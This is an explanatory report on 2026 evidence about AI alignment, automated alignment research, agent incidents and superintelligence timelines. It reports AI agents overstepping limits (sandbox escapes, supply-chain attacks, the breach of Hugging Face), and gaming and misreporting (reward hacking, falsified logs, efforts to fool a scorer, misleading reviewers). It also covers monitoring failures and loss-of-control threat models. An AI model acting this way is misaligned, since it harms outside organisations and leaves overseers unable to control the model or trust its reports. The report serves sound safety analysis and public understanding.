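Anthropic's tests mostly support the hopeful view. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures, but worse than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, although it was somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model reads). In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. The company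 had rated Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general release at that time, as posing very low alignment risk.

Anthropic ran these assessments on its own models. It also changed its alignment training as the models became more capable, so the results can't show that capability itself caused the improvement.

A better-behaved model can still pose more risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times greater. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 4a*, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.8 as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", as quoted by thezvi in *Claude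 Opus 4.8*.

OpenAI's results are more mixed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

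In some runs, Astra continued its attack after being told explicitly that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behavior.

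The two findings can both be true, because OpenAI used a broad set of evaluations, while the institute's result concerns one kind of task. Completing an attack also takes skill, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness, though the harm to the owner of the attacked software is the same either way. The independent result is a good reason not to treat a developer's overall alignment score as a guarantee of how a model will behave in a particular situation.

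The clearest case of alignment getting worse is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

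The same model was better at completing complex tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A builder who finds the side gate locked can phone the owner and wait or climb over the fence, and he will probably climb if his pay depends only on finishing by Friday.

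OpenAI made these measurements itself, though it had little reason to exaggerate a fault that kept it from launching a product. The AI Security Institute's figures are for GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1. The press accounts give no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how much worse GPT-6.1 was.

OpenAI will keep the underlying base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problem, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This suggests the company thinks the fault can be fixed and comes mainly from the later stages of training. A known risk is that if the reward depends on whether the model's reports look honest to a judge, training could produce reports that satisfy the judge without being honest.

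On this evidence, alignment does not consistently get worse as models become more capable. Most of Anthropic's measures improved, while OpenAI's improved and then worsened within one generation. But more capable models can do more damage when they fail, and some can recognise the tests meant to detect those failures. Developers therefore need steadily better alignment, and better evidence of it, to keep the risk from rising.

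### Can AI do the alignment research?

If AI systems could do alignment research, progress in alignment might keep up with progress in capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this with agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten known alignment failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a search could last up to 48 hours.

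The agents tried to raise the model's scores on several public tests at once without significantly harming its general abilities. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test entirely hidden from them. On that hidden test, the top-ranked method beat the untreated model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

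The agents' best method also beat the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers worked on. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. But the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison. The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

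A smaller experiment comes closer to the problem of aligning a superintelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet had raised Opus's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had been optimising for this audit, which covered only the ten chosen failures, so the score may overstate how well aligned Opus became.

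Monitoring found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it misled the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reports came from a confirmed case of cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the suspected cases, so the count could miss any kind of cheating it failed to recognise.

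Researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, ran the study and published the code and benchmarks, so outsiders can check the results. The main limitation is that the agents could only work on failures that somebody already knew how to measure, and repeating the work would not change that.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research is not like this. Even agents that are not trying to sabotage the work may produce a convincing case that the next system is safe, with a serious error that neither they nor the people checking it notice. The developers would then release a misaligned system with more confidence than if they had done no research.

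The time needed to test ideas is another difficulty. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to test, but some failures may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. They suggest training a model on the record of earlier generations of AI to predict which new failures the next generation will have. That could help developers prepare for failures that resemble past ones, but it would be least reliable for a failure that appears only once a system is far more capable than any before it.

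## What have AI agents already done against their instructions?

Researchers set up most of the failures described so far. In 2026 AI agents also broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in any experiment. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day, after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. They took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models, but OpenAI chose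 the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

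Many of the tasks were probably impossible, though OpenAI had not meant them to be. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with one another. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

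### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began on 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in a shared service for installing software, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the service as a message board, and saw agents getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

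On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call said nobody needed to stop it. Responders discovered the takeover only on 4 July, after the agents sent the service so much traffic that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt the service, erasing the notes, and restarted its tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents had been communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

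The research model kept what it had learned even after the notes were erased. Part of its training took place while the message board and the internet access were available. When OpenAI later reviewed that training, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received full credit. Cheating and attempts to break into surrounding systems both became more common as training went on.

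### The attack

Late on 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a message in the rebuilt service asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined in.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task by generating the correct flag, which OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would read a record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI did not run.

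One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents tried to replace their target programs with easier ones. Others worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all the fakes they saw were small, obvious tests. Agents that had little budget left, or whose own tasks seemed hopeless, volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs so that others could learn from the results.

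On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face that somebody had left exposed online. Early the next morning it obtained private data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part in total. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one server, and downloaded four private code repositories. One of them proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code with a harmless-sounding description, but the change never reached the live site. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

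Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder altered public models or datasets. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to concern ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The intrusion got far inside but did little damage to customers, mainly because the agents were looking for something else.

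### What the agents were trying to get

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think its main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked so that the agents could trick it. The researchers used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 focused mainly on the scorer, and about 30 on solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

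The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because most of the agents had both reasons. Ninety-seven agents showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or past attempts, though the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. Still, METR's explanation is more likely, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents continued after recognising that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that it should carry on because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it.

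A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, even though the agents would have sent the email from a computer they had already hacked. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but rarely about how to avoid detection by people.

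The investigation depended on a model that Wijk and colleagues could not fully check, which weakens its findings. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do much of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule that out.

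They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR had said investigators should ask this after such incidents, and that a full investigation might take weeks or months.

### How long it took OpenAI to find out

Hugging Face discovered the attack first, with the help of its AI-based monitoring. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its own data.

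On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a different incident, in which agents had broken out of the shared service and taken over part of OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because of the attack. It then became clear, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, that both companies were probably investigating the same agents.

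OpenAI then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI now has AI models monitor chains of thought across more of its research. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the people who received the alert on 27 June let the test continue.

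### Other incidents in 2026

Other companies' agents have done similar things. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and link to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour in its cybersecurity tests.

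In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and immediately released the first six reports under it (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, it disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

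California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. The alleged targets include Australian government websites. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) adds that agents allegedly gained unauthorised access to a foreign government's databases containing health information. IBTimes UK notes that the 80 incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and that no court has yet tested the claims.

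In one alleged incident, on 20 September, an agent got out of its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. This was after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. Five days later, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. According to the lawsuit, the pause lasted only five days.

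Detection took two hours, much less than in July, but an agent can send thousands of commands in that time. The sandbox had also failed again.

| Incident | Setting | Fault in the setup | Who noticed, and when | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, May | Training | Some tasks required files the agents couldn't reach | OpenAI staff, two weeks after the first request on the board | Partly: OpenAI erased the notes, but the model had already trained with them |
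| OpenAI agents take over the shared service, June | Test | Agents shared one set of credentials | OpenAI's monitoring, after a day; staff found the takeover after nine days | Yes, by rebuilding the service |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Test | Impossible tasks and a service that let agents communicate | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI, after nine days | Access, yes; copied code and data, no |
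| OpenAI agents take over part of its research systems, July | Test | The same shared service | OpenAI, on 19 July, ten days after the first attempts | Mostly, by rebuilding the systems |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Test | Misconfigured tests | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Only partly: the malicious package had already run |
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot, 20 September (alleged) | Training | A gap that remained after OpenAI strengthened security | OpenAI, within minutes; the run went on for two hours | Reviewers could stop the run, but not undo the contact |

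All the incidents in the table took place in training or testing, and none in a product that a customer was using. People outside the companies can't use these incidents to calculate how often agents behave this way, because they don't know how many similar runs ended without trouble. OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

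### Early loss of control, or careless companies?

Some people see these incidents as early examples of AI systems escaping human control. In a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Amodei's warning in September about a swarm of agents reflects the same worry.

The agents' own reasoning is the strongest evidence for this view. Their instructions ruled out what they did, and many recognised this and continued. Hundreds of them divided up the work without being told to form a group, and some gave up their own chances of success to help the others. This is a bad sign for plans to have AI systems watch one another. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate through an approved tool, which may explain some of this behaviour, but the collaboration spread to channels that nobody had approved.

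The behaviour also returned after OpenAI tried to stop it. Agents set up a new message board within three days of the rebuild in July, and another agent allegedly escaped its sandbox in September.

Critics blame companies for being careless with dangerous software. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the US anti-hacking law. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers after a graduate student released it in 1988. The worm was also an experiment that got out of hand, and a court convicted the student. CNA reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blamed a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

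The record also suggests that the agents' setting mattered a great deal. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, turned off safeguards, let the agents share a service, and restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over that service. When it later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and tools from its coding product, the models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. These results are preliminary and come from the company with the most to gain from them, but such a large effect would be hard to explain if the models would try to escape under any circumstances.

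The two views are mostly about different questions. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for severe loss of control: ability, tendency and chance. Carelessness explains how the agents got the chance to act against their instructions, but not why so many of them did.

OpenAI also largely created the tendency, by rewarding agents that cheated in training. That makes the company more responsible, but it doesn't make the problem easy to fix. OpenAI says its training runs are too large for it to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way, and it is probably not the only developer with that difficulty. A more careful company would have stopped the tests in June, but it might still have trained a model that treated the limits of its task as an obstacle.

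### What this says about superintelligence

None of these systems was close to superintelligent. The Hugging Face agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, when they could have submitted the flags they already had. They theorized about why their sandboxes kept restarting, and some of their predictions were quickly proved wrong. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then took their silence as permission. These agents illustrate why Stuart Russell's existential fears are not about today's AI.

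The agents were also only trying to pass a test, a narrower aim than the lasting goals that the argument for loss of control requires. Some of their behavior resembled instrumental convergence. Agents with different tasks all found uses for credentials and internet access, and 66 of the 100 whose motives the investigators classified were interested in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials for general use. But the agents did not consistently try to stay switched on. Several ended their own runs because the information would help the group, or because they judged their tasks lost.

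People eventually stopped the agents, but this is weak evidence that people could stop a much more capable system. Hugging Face could lock the agents out because they depended on access that the company controlled, and investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents had written their plans in readable language. A superintelligence might not depend on such access or write out its plans readably. The attack also does not show that a superintelligence would behave as these agents did, since developers might train it differently and test it more carefully.

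## Is superintelligence near, and is loss of control still speculative?

Critics often dismiss the fear of losing control of a superintelligence as speculative. That word can mean unproven, improbable or distant, and a danger can be any one of these without being the others. The Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable, but not for about a billion years. A large asteroid could hit the Earth next year, and old craters prove that such impacts happen, but the chance is tiny. If a city opens a new kind of bridge tomorrow without testing it, nobody has proved that it will collapse, but the danger isn't distant and nobody has good grounds for calling it improbable.

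People who want to slow AI down think superintelligence is like the bridge.

### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, which times people on a large set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart.

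In the spring of 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the time it takes to get from one to the other is

$$4\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{167}{16}\right)\approx 13.5\text{ months}$$

That would bring month-long tasks within reach in the spring of 2027. If each doubling took seven months, it would take almost two years.

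Neither result gives a date for superintelligence. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so even the starting point is uncertain. A model with a one-month horizon would still fail half of its month-long tasks. A system that can do a month of an ordinary programmer's work does not necessarily outperform the best programmers, let alone the best people in every other field. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they said they did not know what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

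Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the later gains more impressive, but it also shows that extrapolating the trend to tasks much longer than those in the data is risky. Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, is still worried about AI, and Common Dreams quotes him calling on companies to stop training new frontier models immediately.

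METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 20 November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

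One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Breaking into a computer also has a clear test of success, so AI could become extremely good at hacking while still poor at choosing a research topic.

### Benchmarks and real work

Companies' own records are less dramatic than the benchmarks. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

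If a 16-hour horizon applied to this work, the agents would finish well over half of the tasks that take four to eight hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam therefore argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He says benchmarks favour neat tasks that a machine can mark, while real work is messy. He also finds that the gap is growing. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

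Naam is right that a benchmark time horizon does not describe how AI performs in everyday work. His case against rapid progress is weaker, because the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. It would be wrong to conclude from these figures that AI research is automated or that it has stalled.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The shortest forecast timelines to superintelligence depend on recursive self-improvement. METR looked for this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI had probably already made progress there much faster.

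Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It estimated, with much less confidence, that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

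This is the most important new evidence on how near superintelligence might be, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a financial incentive to show that its product was improving quickly. METR's independence reduces the concern about that incentive, but it doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

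Even the full data would leave room for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR discarded the most extreme evidence, informal polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

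A speed-up in AI research also may not sustain itself. If a new model doubles the pace of research, researchers will use up the easy ideas sooner, and the next improvement will be harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if each generation of AI adds enough speed to more than offset that growing difficulty. Infobae reported that people still did most of the research at Anthropic, with AI as an assistant, but that there were signs fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident. The evidence suggests that an acceleration has already begun, but it is unclear whether it will sustain itself.

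Other companies describe something similar. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". In the personal newsletter *2027*, therandomarchivist quotes this remark and adds that OpenAI has rated a newer model, Astra 6.2, as having "High" capability in AI self-improvement. Such statements show what the companies believe about their own work, but they are much weaker evidence than a measurement.

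### What the forecasts predict

METR's report changed some forecasts within days. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers, with no humans, over the best human team in the world without AI. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to superintelligence as most people define it.

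They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups that workers report gave mid-2028. They also ran their own model of AI progress and kept only the runs that matched METR's finding, which they took to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. The median date in those runs was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a slower start in May 2026.

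Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Either the world has changed faster than they expected, or something is wrong with the model or the measurement. They kept the model and could not say with confidence why it had failed. They also published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that there might be errors. Most of the methods that point to 2027 rely on the same recent burst of progress, so they are not independent support for that date.

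Others were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano, who had long expected people to have years to study systems of about human level, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complains that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome when it is only a realistic possibility.

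A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a much later median date for AGI, 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. On Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts, the dates in July were 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and 2032 for a fully general one. These forecasters were not all predicting the same thing.

| Forecaster | What would arrive | When | Condition |
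|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents that might be able to take over the internet | Within 6 to 12 months | Unless companies spend more time on safeguards |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
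| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a set of language, exam and video game tests | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |

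Amodei's warning has the shortest timeline, but it doesn't require superintelligence. A swarm of agents could do enormous damage with the hacking skills that AI is acquiring fastest, even if none of them could run a hospital or write a decent novel.

The 2050 forecast is later partly because its test is demanding. A system that surpassed nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants but remained a mediocre primary school teacher would not pass. Metaculus's later date depends partly on robotics, which has little to do with whether a system could escape control. The experts and the Metaculus forecasters gave these answers before METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

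That is a good reason to think 2050 is too late, but it doesn't make 2027 right. Forecasters who were too slow last time can overcorrect. Bengio and colleagues, writing in February, thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at the same rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. METR's findings favour the last of these, but they cover one company over one year. Superintelligence within a few years is now a serious possibility, though far from established. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, claims more than anyone knows in saying flatly that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming". So does Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, in announcing that it "is arriving".

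### What the experiments have proved

Loss of control could be a near-term danger even if no one has proved that the danger is real. The review by Uuk and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to assess the evidence for active loss of control. They found 19 studies that tested for eight properties that theorists think could help a system escape control. They left out passive loss of control.

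Three of the authors scored each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to. A driving test that consisted of a quiz about road signs, for example, would measure memory more than driving. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole skill, which a driving test of nothing but parking would not. External validity is whether the result would hold in the real world. The result of a driving test in an empty car park may not hold on a motorway.

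Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" score made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, the evidence counted as strong if the study had at least two "reasonable" scores, and weak if it had mostly "proceed with caution" scores. The authors then combined the studies for each property and checked how stricter or more generous scoring would change the verdict.

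| Property | Assessments | Verdict | With stricter scoring | With more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning the wrong aim) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
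| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe only the quality and direction of the evidence. They give no probability, so the term does not mean "unlikely". Evidence can be weak because a danger is small or because nobody has been able to test for it properly. Here the experiments mostly found the worrying behavior, but in artificial conditions. In the self-preservation studies, for example, researchers put models in a crisis and gave them strong hints about what was at stake, so a model might have been playing a role or following instructions.

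No study got a "reasonable" score for external validity, and perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties ever should. A realistic test of whether a system can copy itself across the internet and survive would require letting it try. So conclusive proof may require an experiment that no responsible researcher would run.

Another limit is that the review favored influential studies, so it probably includes too many striking results, since experiments that find nothing get less attention. The lead author, Risto Uuk, and two of his five co-authors also list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. That is a reason to look closely at their method, but the review called most of the evidence weak, which does little to help the campaign.

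The review's most serious limitation is its age. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, so it covers none of the 2026 incidents, which supply some of the evidence it found missing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, though nobody had told them to attack it or staged a crisis to provoke them. The attack strengthens the evidence for agency and reward hacking, and the agents' attempts to falsify records add some evidence of deception. The attack adds much less evidence of self-preservation, because several agents ended their own runs, and it doesn't show that a system can survive on its own outside its developer's computers.

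The conclusion about situational awareness is now the most outdated. In the strongest study supporting it, models from early 2025 failed tests of whether they understood their own circumstances. That result applies only to the models tested, and later models may pass. By 2026, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use.

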